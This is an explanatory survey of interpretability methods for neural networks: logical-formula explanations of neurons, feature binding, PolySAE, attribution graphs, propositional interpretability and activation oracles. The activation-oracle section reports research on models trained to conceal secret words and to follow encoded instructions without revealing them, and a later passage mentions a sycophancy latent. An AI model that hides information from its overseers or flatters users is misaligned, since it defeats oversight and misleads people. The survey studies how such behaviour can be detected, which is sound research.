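Mu and Andreas first studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to 10 concepts, an increase of 68 percent, and longer formulas added little. One neuron had the single label "bullring", which scored 0.05. Its 10-concept formula, which includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, scored 0.17. The neuron evidently responds to sports grounds in general. Formulas also distinguished between neurons that shared a single label, such as the 15 labelled "pool table".

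Mu and Andreas's other experiment concerned natural language inference. In this task, a network decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They trained a small network on the 570,000 sentence pairs of the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus and examined 1,024 neurons near its output. They used 10,000 further pairs to find the formulas. Each concept was the presence in either sentence of one of the 2,000 most common words or of a part of speech, or one of four levels of word overlap between the sentences. The formulas could also use an operator, NEIGHBORS, which stood for the five words closest in meaning to a given word.

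Many neurons follow crude rules. One fires when the premise mentions a man and the hypothesis doesn't, and pushes the network towards "contradiction". Another fires when the hypothesis contains "nobody", and a third when the two sentences share most of their words. None of these rules is a sound way to judge whether one sentence implies another.

Mu and Andreas then used the formulas to construct inputs that the networks would misclassify. Given a premise about three women preparing a meal, the network correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as entailed. They changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the premise neither entails nor contradicts, and the network output "contradiction", as they expected from the formula for the "nobody" neuron. One of the neurons that contribute most to the scene label "swimming hole" fires for water that isn't blue. Colouring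 the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole changed the label to "grotto", and several other networks trained on the same scenes made the same mistake. Pasting an igloo into a corridor produced the label "clean room", but only in the network whose neurons they had examined.

These edits are good evidence that the formulas are informative, because someone who had read only the formula could predict the mistake. But the evidence is selected examples rather than a success rate, and the result can depend on the size of the pasted object.

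Whether a well-explained neuron is useful depends on the task. In the scene network, the better a formula matched a neuron, the more accurate the network was on inputs where that neuron fired (a correlation of 0.31). In the language network, the correlation was negative (−0.60). Mu and Andreas attribute this to the difficulty of the language task, which simple rules about words cannot solve. A neuron that such a rule describes well is therefore probably responding to an accidental pattern in the training data.

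### Activity below the top half percent

Most of these results describe only the places where a neuron is most active. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, objected that the 0.5 percent threshold is arbitrary. In their preliminary experiments, moving it changed the explanations, and the network used several ranges of activation to make its decisions. They grouped each neuron's activations above zero by strength and searched for a separate formula for each group.

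A logical formula is either true or false, so it can't express the strength of a response, whereas a list of latents at least gives a number for each one. Using five activation ranges partly fixes this, because a description can then show that a neuron responds weakly to one thing and strongly to another. Some ranges had no specific formula, and La Rosa and colleagues called the activations in them unspecialised.

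La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, reported how well such formulas fit the 512 neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. They used human-annotated images and formulas of up to three concepts. The average IoU was 0.219 in the lowest of the five ranges and 0.070 in the highest. In the highest range, the formula's pixels covered only 18 percent of the places where the neuron was active, and the neuron was active on only 14 percent of the formula's pixels. So even a formula chosen as the best of its length usually describes a small part of what a neuron does. The neurons' activation maps are too coarse to follow the outline of a chair, which explains some of the mismatch but probably not most of it.

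### The limit of the vocabulary

Longer formulas and better searches can close only part of this gap. In the six-place example, places 5 and 6 are both annotated with A and C but not B, so any formula built from these concepts must be true at both places or false at both. This didn't matter when the neuron fired at neither. But if the neuron also fired at place 5 and not at place 6, the best formula of any length would be "A OR C", which wrongly includes place 6 and scores 4/5.

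This is the only limit on what formulas of unlimited length can express. A researcher can turn any yes-or-no condition on the annotations into an OR of ANDs, by writing one AND for each pattern of annotations that should count and joining the ANDs with OR. In the example, this gives "(A AND B AND C) OR (A AND B AND NOT C) OR (C AND NOT A AND NOT B)", which is true at exactly places 1, 2 and 3. But *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* points out that the number of terms can grow exponentially with the number of concepts. Such a formula fits as well as the vocabulary permits, but a reader learns little more from it than from a table of the cases.

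Going beyond the limit requires adding concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary method lets the user type any list of concepts, and a segmentation model then annotates the images by assigning a concept from the list to each pixel. The user can look at the resulting formulas, add a concept that seems to be missing and run the search again. In the example, a new concept that covers place 5 but not place 6 would remove the tie.

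The automatic annotations worked about as well as human ones on the same ResNet-18. With them, the average IoU was 0.212 instead of 0.219 in the lowest range and 0.079 instead of 0.070 in the highest. The segmentation model assigns each pixel only one concept from each list, so AND is useful only between lists, such as objects and colours. A person must also think of the missing concept and have a name for it, and the segmentation model must be able to recognise it, so the method can extend the vocabulary only to properties that people have already named. Other researchers drop the vocabulary and have a model write free-text captions for neurons.

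### One function or a list of several

A long OR can mean two very different things. It might describe one property for which the vocabulary has no word, or it might list several unrelated things that happen to activate the same neuron. Mu and Andreas looked at a random sample of 128 neurons from the scene network, with formulas of up to 10 concepts, to see which was more common. They judged that 40 of them, or 31 percent, fired for at least some unrelated concepts. The other 88 seemed to have learned something meaningful:

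- For 50 neurons, the concepts were plainly related, such as different kinds of tower.
- For 28, the concepts looked unrelated as words, but the images had something in common. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a neuron that detects vertical rails, which Broden has no annotation for.
- For 10, the formula narrowed a concept, as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" does.

The neuron for vertical rails complicates the case for logical combinations. Its formula is fairly accurate, but a reader who saw only the formula would take it for a random list. Mu and Andreas recognised the common property by looking at the pictures, and described it in words that the vocabulary lacked. The formula and the phrase "vertical rails" also make different predictions. A photograph of a prison cell has vertical rails but no cradle, bus or fire escape, so the neuron should fire if the phrase is right but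 not if the formula is. Tests like this could replace some of the judgement by eye behind the 69 percent figure.

IoU cannot make the distinction because it depends only on which places a formula covers. It also tends to reward length. Raising the maximum length cannot lower the best possible score, because the shorter formulas remain available, and La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can inflate IoU. Mu and Andreas found that 97 percent of the formulas were unique to one neuron at a length of three, and all of them were at a length of 10, which they took as evidence that neurons specialise. But with billions of formulas available for 512 neurons, we should expect few repeats whether or not neurons specialise.

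A high score can even come from a formula that conveys almost no information. One neuron in the language network had an IoU of 0.586, far above the others Mu and Andreas displayed. Its formula is true when the premise contains a noun and the hypothesis does not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", which is the case for most pairs of sentences. A condition that is always true has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the neuron fires, so it scores high for any neuron that fires often. Mu and Andreas described this neuron's function as unclear.

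Superposition could also explain the long ORs. If a neuron takes part in several features, its best formula will list them all, whereas an SAE might give each feature its own latent with a short label. A defender of large dictionaries can therefore argue that ORs of unrelated concepts show only that neurons were the wrong thing to describe. This argument is weaker for the 10 neurons whose formulas narrow a concept, because "water that isn't blue" is a single compound condition, and a latent could respond to it just as a neuron does.

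### Overlap and cause

A formula can match a neuron's activity without identifying what makes the neuron fire. La Rosa and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires when an image contains a plane. If every plane in the collection is in the sky, the images cannot show whether a plane alone is enough to make the neuron fire or whether it must be surrounded by sky. Pixel annotations help by showing which part of the image the activity falls on, but a neuron active on the plane may still depend on the sky around it.

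A "NOT" can be similarly unsupported. Beam search described one neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This seems to mean that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but La Rosa and Gilpin found that no image in the collection showed a ball pit in a dining room. The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" has the same score and does not exclude ball pits in dining rooms.

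Changing the input is a better test than searching for more overlap. La Rosa and colleagues propose a measure called label masking, in which a researcher hides everything in the image except the parts the formula refers to and checks whether the neuron's activations stay the same. If they do, those parts of the image are enough to produce them. If the activations change, the result is harder to interpret, because an image with most of its content hidden is unlike anything in the network's training data, and that alone could disturb the neuron.

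Mu and Andreas's edited images and sentences are also experiments of this kind. The neurons they studied feed directly into the output, so Mu and Andreas could read from the weights which answer each neuron favours, choose an edit that should activate it, and check the network's answer. But painting water blue or adding "nobody" changes many neurons at once, so the experiments cannot show that the chosen neuron was responsible. Mu and Andreas caution against treating the formulas as causal proof, and against concluding from a missing formula that a network lacks a concept.

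### From neurons to latents

Little of this work applies directly to latents. La Rosa and Gilpin left SAEs out of their comparisons because an SAE describes a whole layer, while their formulas describe where in an image a single neuron is active. The procedure would transfer easily, but finding text annotated for enough concepts would be harder. For the language network, Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above zero, and the same rule suits latents, most of which are exactly zero on any given input.

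A concept can also be described as a logical combination of latents. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask when one latent, or several together, can pick out that set. Describing latents as sets makes some of their known oddities easier to state. In feature absorption, for example, a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers, so its real condition has the form "general AND NOT specific". Zhang and colleagues also show that the latent that best matches a concept may be better labelled with a different concept. The best latent for "dog", for example, might respond to animals in general, so "animal" would be a better label. They organise the resulting many-to-many matches using formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that groups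 objects by the attributes they all share. Each such group corresponds to an AND of latents.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) comes closer to the original idea of replacing labels with formulas. It describes features in attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. One kind of rule, such as "Vancouver … speaks → English", describes how an earlier token and the current one together make a particular output more likely. Other rules, called absence rules, work similarly to NOT. A feature's full description is a collection of rules, much like an OR of ANDs, and the paper scores it by precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted activations that occur, and recall is the share of actual activations that the rules predict.

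The descriptions are still incomplete, because the paper doesn't put the output features into words. Its rules are also only approximate for models with other kinds of layer between the attention layers, which includes nearly all language models. The rules go slightly beyond AND, OR and NOT, because "Vancouver" has to come before "speaks" and a plain AND ignores order.

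## The case for relations, propositions and circuits

The labels "yellow", "broken", "shovel" and "handle" fit both a yellow shovel with a broken handle and a broken shovel with a yellow handle. Joining the labels with AND, OR and NOT doesn't distinguish the two, just as it couldn't show whether Ann owed Ben money or Ben owed Ann. The list lacks binding, a representation of which property belongs to which object. People who think a description has to state relations expect labels to leave gaps like this throughout a network. They propose to fill the gaps with statements about objects, whole propositions, or an account of how one feature affects another.

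Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) used fruit to illustrate the same problem in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. If a network represents colours and shapes as separate features, a red apple with a green pear activates the same features as a green apple with a red pear. They argued that the inability to bind features flexibly was the underlying reason neural networks generalised less well than people. But a language model that can identify which of two people lives in Italy must somehow connect the person to the country, so researchers have looked for the mechanism that does this.

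### Sums and roles

Adding feature vectors loses the binding. Suppose "yellow" has the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) and "broken" has the direction (0, 1, 0, 0). Their sum is (1, 1, 0, 0) for both shovels. (The vectors for "shovel" and "handle" are also the same in both cases, so we can leave them out.)

Now suppose the network multiplies the properties of the whole object by one matrix, A, and the properties of its part by another, B. Let A leave a vector unchanged, and let B swap its first two entries with its last two. Then the sums differ:

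- Yellow shovel, broken handle: (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)
- Broken shovel, yellow handle: (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The two sums differ by (A − B)(yellow − broken), where each word stands for its vector. The network can therefore distinguish the shovels as long as the role matrices A and B map yellow − broken to different vectors.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys mechanisms like this one, most of which use matrices, tensors or references between tokens. Its general formula for binding with matrices is r = Ax + By, where x and y are the two things in the pair. If A and B are random matrices that preserve lengths and angles, the directions Avᵢ and Bvᵢ for each feature vᵢ will be nearly perpendicular. A probe can then detect whether feature i is in the first role by taking the inner product of r with Avᵢ. This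 binding increases interference, because the same space now holds twice as many directions.

An attention layer does something similar when it transforms information from other positions with a matrix and adds the result to the current activation. The resemblance is loose, because attention matrices keep only part of the information and may be close to one another or to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

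An SAE trained on such sums should learn both copies of every feature, one for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. With m underlying features, the dictionary needs 2m latents. Someone labelling the latents from excerpts might well call both copies of a feature "yellow".

Echo features make large dictionaries somewhat easier to defend. A dictionary with one latent for each ordered pair of players needed 999,000 latents to represent who beat whom among 1,000 players. If the network has separate roles for the winner and the loser of each of two matches, 4,000 latents are enough to represent both results. But the labels must then include the roles, and the dictionary doesn't show which latents are copies of the same feature. Finding a single matrix that maps many latents to their echoes would be strong evidence for this mechanism and would help organise the dictionary.

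Duplicates could also mislead a researcher who wants to change what a model does. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds Atᵢ₋₁, a transformed copy of the previous token's activation, to the current token's activation, tᵢ. A direction v for toxic content then has an echo, Av, which indicates that the previous token was toxic. A probe trained only on texts that end in a harmless word might rely entirely on Av and predict toxic output well. Subtracting Av might still do little to reduce that output if the current word's toxicity has more effect on what the model writes next. This example is hypothetical, but several studies have found that the best direction for predicting a behaviour differs from the best direction for causing it.

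### Tensors

Another way to bind x and y is to multiply every entry of one by every entry of the other, which gives the table xyᵀ. The order matters, since xyᵀ and yxᵀ are usually different. Anyone who knows y can recover the direction of x from the table. But for GPT-2's activations, which have 768 numbers each, the table would have 589,824 entries, so a network would have to compress it back to 768 and accept some error.

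This kind of binding gives every pair of features its own direction, so m features produce up to m² directions. An SAE might find latents for the common pairs and miss the rest. For example, "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough to get a latent, while "inspiring architecture" is too rare. Wattenberg and Viégas call the missed features "dark matter". They point out that Bricken and colleagues found one latent for prepositions in scientific texts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no single latent for English prepositions in general. Binding by multiplication would produce this pattern, though other explanations are possible. More direct tests have had mixed results. A study of CLIP, a network that matches images to captions, was largely negative, but recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time, show some signs of tensor-like structure.

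### References between tokens

A relation may also be split across several activations. Programmers have two standard ways to link pieces of data, and Wattenberg and Viégas describe evidence that language models use something like both.

A pointer links one piece of information to another by recording where the second is stored. Prakash and colleagues (2024) traced a circuit in which attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, seem to connect an entity to a description of its state elsewhere in the text by moving information about positions.

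The other is a shared identifier. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found a small part of the activation space in which two tokens have similar vectors if they belong together. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France, the activations for "Greg" and "Italy" match there, as do those for "Anna" and "France". The identifiers could be effectively random for each text, as long as different ones are far apart. This would be a serious problem for an SAE, which learns directions that recur across many texts. Even if it found a latent there, the latent would have no meaning to label, because only the match between two activations means anything.

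Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) then used the identifiers to read statements from a model's activations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes one probe that detects names, another that detects countries, and a binding probe that determines which name goes with which country. Together they produce statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). This is probably the best evidence that descriptions should include relations, because the statements distinguish situations that the labels "Greg", "Anna", "Italy" and "France" cannot. But the researchers had to choose the relation in advance and train the probes on texts with known answers. An SAE requires neither step, and nobody yet has an equally general way to discover relations.

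Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training a dictionary on the differences between pairs of activations, whose latents might then stand for relations. There is some support for this in BERT, an early language model. Researchers found a matrix M for which

‖Mtᵢ − Mtⱼ‖² ≈ the number of steps between words i and j in the sentence's grammatical tree

where tᵢ and tⱼ are the activations for the two words. Information about grammar is therefore present in the differences between activations, though it does not follow that a dictionary would divide it into readable relations.

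### A decoder that multiplies

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the SAE but let its decoder multiply latents as well as add them. Their main example is "Starbucks". A standard SAE can give the company its own latent, which hides any connection with stars or coffee. It can also describe the company as "star" plus "coffee", but a text that mentions stars and coffee separately might get the same description.

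PolySAE leaves the encoder alone and adds two terms to the decoder:

x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

The first two terms are the ordinary SAE. The list z ⊗ z contains the product zᵢzⱼ for every pair of latents, and each column of B is a direction that the decoder adds in proportion to one of these products. The column for "star" and "coffee" therefore has no effect unless both latents are active. The last term does the same for triples. Training sets λ₂ and λ₃, and if both are zero, only the first two terms remain.

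Storing B in full would be impractical, because for GPT-2 and a dictionary of 16,384 latents it would have 768 × 16,384² entries, or about 206 billion. Koromilas and colleagues therefore use a low-rank factorisation, which builds all the columns from a small number of shared parts. The decoder first computes 64 weighted sums of the latents and squares each one. Squaring a sum produces products of pairs of latents, because (p + q)² = p² + 2pq + q². If p comes from "star" and q from "coffee", 2pq is zero unless both are active. A small matrix then turns the 64 squares into a vector of 768 entries. For GPT-2, these additions increase the total size of the SAE by about 3 percent.

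They compared PolySAE with standard SAEs on four language models, using three methods of enforcing sparsity. For each of six classification tasks, such as identifying a programming language, they picked the one latent whose average activation differed most between the classes and measured how well it sorted the examples. PolySAE's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 8 points higher on average. The average gain was about 12 points for GPT-2 but only 3 for Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the four models, so it is unclear how large the gain would be in models the size of current commercial ones.

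PolySAE did not improve the reconstructions, however. Its error was higher in 7 of the 12 comparisons and lower in 3, though the differences were small. If products make up an important part of the activations, a decoder that can both add and multiply should have left a smaller error. The better classification scores may instead mean that PolySAE's individual latents are cleaner. Koromilas and colleagues suggest something similar, that the products absorb variation due to context that would otherwise end up in the latents.

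To find out whether the products capture more than which latents tend to appear together, they measured the correlation between an interaction's strength and how often its two latents were active at the same time. The correlation was 0.06, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of a standard SAE's latents. The low correlation shows that the interactions don't simply copy these frequencies, but random interactions would have a low correlation too. The covariance is not a very fair comparison, because it is itself a measure of how latents vary together.

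A better guide is how many interactions make sense. Koromilas and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score 70,000 pairs of latents on how well each pair's interaction matched the concept the two latents suggest. About 12 percent, or 8,550 pairs, scored above 0.9. That is a useful number of new combinations, but most of the scored interactions still have no clear reading.

They also tried to steer GPT-2 with pairs of latents. When they added the directions for "canada" and "oil", the model completed a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL". The corresponding directions from a standard SAE produced "Trans Mountain". Across 324 combinations of prompt and concept, PolySAE's directions made the intended word more likely relative to other words in 71 percent of cases and less likely in only three. But the researchers added only the two latents' ordinary directions and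 left out the product terms, so the experiment shows that PolySAE learns useful directions for single latents but doesn't test the interactions.

PolySAE also cannot separate the two shovels by multiplying features. If the encoder gives "yellow", "broken", "shovel" and "handle" the same strengths in both cases, their products and the reconstruction are the same too. The product of "yellow" and "shovel" is positive even when only the handle is yellow. Products help with compounds such as "Starbucks", where it is enough to know that two features occur together, but binding requires latents that already encode roles or identifiers.

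### From latents to steps

Lists of latents also leave out how one latent affects another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with attribution graphs, which show how information flows from a prompt, through labelled latents, to the model's next word.

They start with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts what a layer will output instead of copying an activation. It replaces the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers that process each position in the text separately. In their cross-layer version, a latent reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the output of every MLP from that layer on:

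ŷ^ℓ = the sum of W^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′ over all layers ℓ′ up to and including ℓ

Here a^ℓ′ is the list of latent strengths at layer ℓ′, W^(ℓ′→ℓ) is the decoder matrix from layer ℓ′ to layer ℓ, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, another of Anthropic's models, has 30 million latents.

For a given prompt, the researchers then record how much each position attends to every other position, along with the scaling factors the model applies to its activations, and hold both fixed. This makes the direct effect of one latent on another a multiplication. If latent s has strength a and the connecting weight is w, s contributes a × w to latent t. Latent t becomes active if the sum of the contributions it receives passes its threshold.

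Suppose, using invented numbers, that "Texas" has strength 2.0 and a weight of 1.1 to the latent "say Austin", and that "say a capital" has strength 1.5 and a weight of 1.2 to the same latent. They contribute 2.2 and 1.8, for a total of 4.0. If the threshold is 3, "say Austin" becomes active, but neither contribution would be enough alone. The graph therefore contains a logical AND and shows which parts of the network supply its two inputs.

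The full graph is too large to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of links. An algorithm removes the nodes and links that influence the output least, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of 10 while keeping about 80 percent of the explained behaviour. That can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so the researchers group similar latents and name each group to make a diagram that people can follow.

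### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion to the paper by Ameisen's team, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

A list of labels for this prompt might include "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas" and "Austin", which fits at least two explanations. The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas. Or it might go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", in which case "Texas" is active only because the prompt mentions a Texan city. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary of the research, reports that the graph supports the two-step explanation, with "Texas" combining with "say a capital" to produce "Austin". The labels alone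 don't show that the model used the location of Dallas to find the answer.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* reports that, to check this, the researchers replaced the model's representation of "Texas" with that of "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". If "Texas" had been irrelevant to the answer, the model should have kept answering "Austin". In a similar experiment with the prompt "the opposite of small is", they replaced the values for "antonym" with those for "synonym", and the model produced "little" instead of "large".

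An attribution graph adds only arrows to the labels, and each arrow means that one latent raises or lowers another. If "raises" and "lowers" count as ways of combining labels, the graph goes beyond the labels only by combining them. But it contains information that is missing from a list of the labels, or from formulas that join them using only AND, OR and NOT.

These results are strong evidence that some descriptions need to include steps, but weaker evidence of how often the method can find those steps, because the published graphs are for selected prompts.

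### What the graphs leave out

The transcoder is only an approximate substitute for the MLPs. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in a small 18-layer language model, its most likely next word matched the original model's for 50 percent of the prompts. The test was fairly demanding because they used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. For each graph, they add the transcoder's errors back in so that the output matches exactly. These errors appear as nodes with no inputs, so the graph doesn't show where they come from.

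A graph can match the model's output exactly without describing how the model computes it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed individual latents and checked whether the rest of the model responded as the graph predicted. The responses generally agreed with the graphs in direction and pattern, with some deviations.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a one-week research project, identified one way that the graphs can go wrong. In a toy model with a known mechanism, the transcoder produced the correct output but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. A cross-layer latent can write directly to later layers, so it can bypass the latents in between, and the sparsity penalty rewards it for doing so. The project also found preliminary signs of this in real language models, where different kinds of transcoder sometimes gave very different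 explanations of the same behaviour. This should not make us much more doubtful about "Texas", because the error removes steps rather than inventing them, but it does mean that a graph with no intermediate step is poor evidence that the model took none.

The largest omission concerns attention. The method holds the attention pattern fixed, so it can show what information moved between positions but not why. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the prompt introduces the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and then opens a bracket with the letter N, which the model completes with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the three letters, but hardly any influence from "National". They suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph cannot show.

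This matters especially for binding. If a model uses identifiers to look up where Greg lives, it does so by attending to "Italy" and not to "France". The original graphs would show "Italy" reaching the output, but not why the model attended to it instead of "France".

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as well. How strongly one position attends to another depends on a product of two vectors, one computed from each position's activation. If both activations are written as sums of latents, this product splits into one term for each pair of latents. Unlike PolySAE's products, these terms are not symmetric, because one latent comes from the position that attends and the other from the position it attends to. Such a description could in principle explain why the model attended to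 "Italy".

The graphs also describe one prompt at a time. The transcoder's weights are the same for all prompts, so a researcher could try to read general rules from them, but Ameisen and colleagues found these weights harder to interpret because of interference between latents. They did work out how their small model adds small numbers.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for other companies' models, and researchers from several organisations have since replicated and extended it. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes an attempt to automate reading the graphs. Its evidence so far comes from one small model and short factual prompts similar to the Dallas example, and it does not yet cover attention.

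### Concepts and propositions

Chalmers, a philosopher, argues that interpretability needs to recover propositions as well as concepts. A proposition, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is large", can be true or false, while "Golden Gate Bridge" and "large" are only concepts. In his starkest example, the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system. The system might represent "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and a safety researcher would need to know which.

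Adding the label "not" to the list wouldn't fully solve this, because the list still wouldn't show what "not" applies to, which is the binding problem again. Chalmers adds that knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a system can have different attitudes to it. An AI system might represent that members of some group are often refused loans because it believes this, because it is pursuing it as a goal, or because it is supposing it for the sake of argument. Beliefs, desires and suppositions are propositional attitudes, and Chalmers uses "propositional interpretability" to mean interpreting a system in terms of them.

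Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is to build a thought logger, which would use the computational facts about an AI system to produce a running list of its attitudes. For a system playing chess, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 percent confidence that moving the queen to f8 would win, a new goal of making that move, and then the move. Chalmers also imagines a version that records which attitudes led to which others, which would resemble an attribution graph with statements as its nodes instead of labelled latents.

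He regards SAEs as a promising start, because they can produce a list of active concepts that nobody specified in advance. Some latents might even stand for propositions, such as one said to represent that a piece of code is unsafe. But he rules out a separate latent for every proposition. More plausibly, a network builds "Australia is hot" from its representations of "Australia" and "hot", and a description must show how it joined them. Attitudes may be even harder to capture, since it is not obvious that SAEs find latents for goals or probabilities.

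A label can also be ambiguous between a concept the model represents and a trait it displays. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet. Chalmers points out that when this latent is active, the model could be behaving sycophantically without representing the concept of sycophancy, just as a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery.

Other methods deal with propositions more directly but have their own limits. Meng and colleagues (2022) found activations in a language model's middle layers that were crucial for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After they edited the model to answer "Rome", it also began advising people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. This suggests that the edit changed a belief, but the model still did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower", whereas someone who believed the tower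 was in Rome would. The method also handles only one fact at a time, which a researcher must choose beforehand.

### Is there a log to find?

Chalmers argues that interpretability can explain an AI system's behaviour using "model" and "goal", which can play the same role as "belief" and "desire" without implying that the system has a mind. Even a thermostat, in some sense, represents the current temperature and has a target. He offers these weaker notions in reply to people who object that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs or desires.

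A more practical difficulty is how much to log. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France is also disposed to accept "Paris is the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese", and endless similar statements. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most important ones. But two networks with the same log entry can still have different circuits. One might store a compound statement and retrieve it whole, while the other stores one of its parts and works out the rest when asked. Changing that part would affect the two networks differently, so predicting the effect requires knowing the circuit as well as the proposition.

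*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, raises a deeper problem. It draws on the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, who argued that the evidence about a person may fit several incompatible interpretations equally well. For instance, an agent that stays out of a room might want to avoid the dark and believe the room is dark, or want to avoid the cold and believe it is cold. More observations would settle this case, but according to the argument some disagreements would remain after all possible observations, even if we assume the agent is rational. If so, there would be no single correct log, and a thought logger's output would depend partly on its builders' choices.

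Davidson's interpreter could observe only behaviour, but researchers who study AI systems can also inspect and change every activation, as they did when they replaced "Texas" with "California". Two logs that list different goals for a model will often predict different results for some such intervention. According to the abstract, looking inside may not settle the matter, and we must either find stricter constraints on interpretation or abandon the idea that attitudes are whatever best makes sense of a system. SAEs have a milder version of the same problem, since two lists of latents can rebuild one activation equally well. A wrong choice of latents might mislabel a headline, but a wrong choice of attitudes could affect whether people trust the system, because two logs could make all the same predictions and still list different goals.

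## The case for free-text descriptions

A sentence such as "Djokovic beat Nadal" keeps the relations and propositions that a list of labels loses. People who favour free text therefore want to drop the list and have a language model describe each activation in sentences.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) at Anthropic, object that an SAE can describe an activation only as a weighted sum of latents from a fixed vocabulary. The logit lens, an older method that turns an activation into a score for each token the model can output, has the same limit, with tokens in place of latents. A description can't mention anything the vocabulary lacks, and someone still has to work out what the existing entries mean. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an NLA as replacing both the vocabulary and its labels with ordinary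 English.

Getting a language model to describe a particular activation correctly in English is difficult because nobody has a set of correct descriptions to train it on.

### Asking a language model about activations

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, use no training. A researcher records an activation and inserts it into a new prompt, in place of a token or at a later layer (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, *Activation Oracles*, 2025). The language model then processes the inserted vector along with the words around it, and the text it writes next is the description.

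LatentQA, also from 2024, adds training on questions with known answers. Researchers give a model hidden instructions, such as "talk like a pirate", and record its activations during a conversation. They then train a copy of the model to answer questions about those activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The hidden instructions supply the correct answers.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models of this kind, which they call activation oracles, on a wider mixture of about a million examples. Some were LatentQA questions, and some were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded activations. Any text can supply these prediction examples, so nobody has to write answers for them.

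The oracles were tested on three tasks involving models trained to withhold information. In one, twenty versions of the language model Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used activations. In another, the model followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle's accuracy was 59 percent, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method. Methods that only prompt the model, for example by having it continue a text that begins "The secret is", did better than the oracle on one of the three tasks.

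An oracle might succeed by reconstructing the input text from the activations and answering questions about that text. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, gave them prompts that contained only a person's name, and asked the oracle questions such as what the person's favourite food was. Accuracy was about 14 percent for the open models, compared with 5 percent for an untrained copy, and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles therefore recovered some information that was not in the prompt, though not much. The open models themselves answered more than 80 percent of such questions when asked directly.

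An oracle has to be asked a question, and the question can give away the answer. If a researcher asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle might answer yes only because that sounds plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question changed the oracles' scores by as much as 10 percent. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often give an answer when they should express uncertainty, because they weren't trained to express it.

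### Text that has to pass through a list

Free text and dictionaries can also work together. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built a system that answers questions in English from a sparse list of latents. Its encoder has 32,768 latents and keeps the 16 strongest at each token position. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its latents have to be useful for many questions. The decoder, a lightly modified copy of the language model under study, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the question and those latents but not the original activations.
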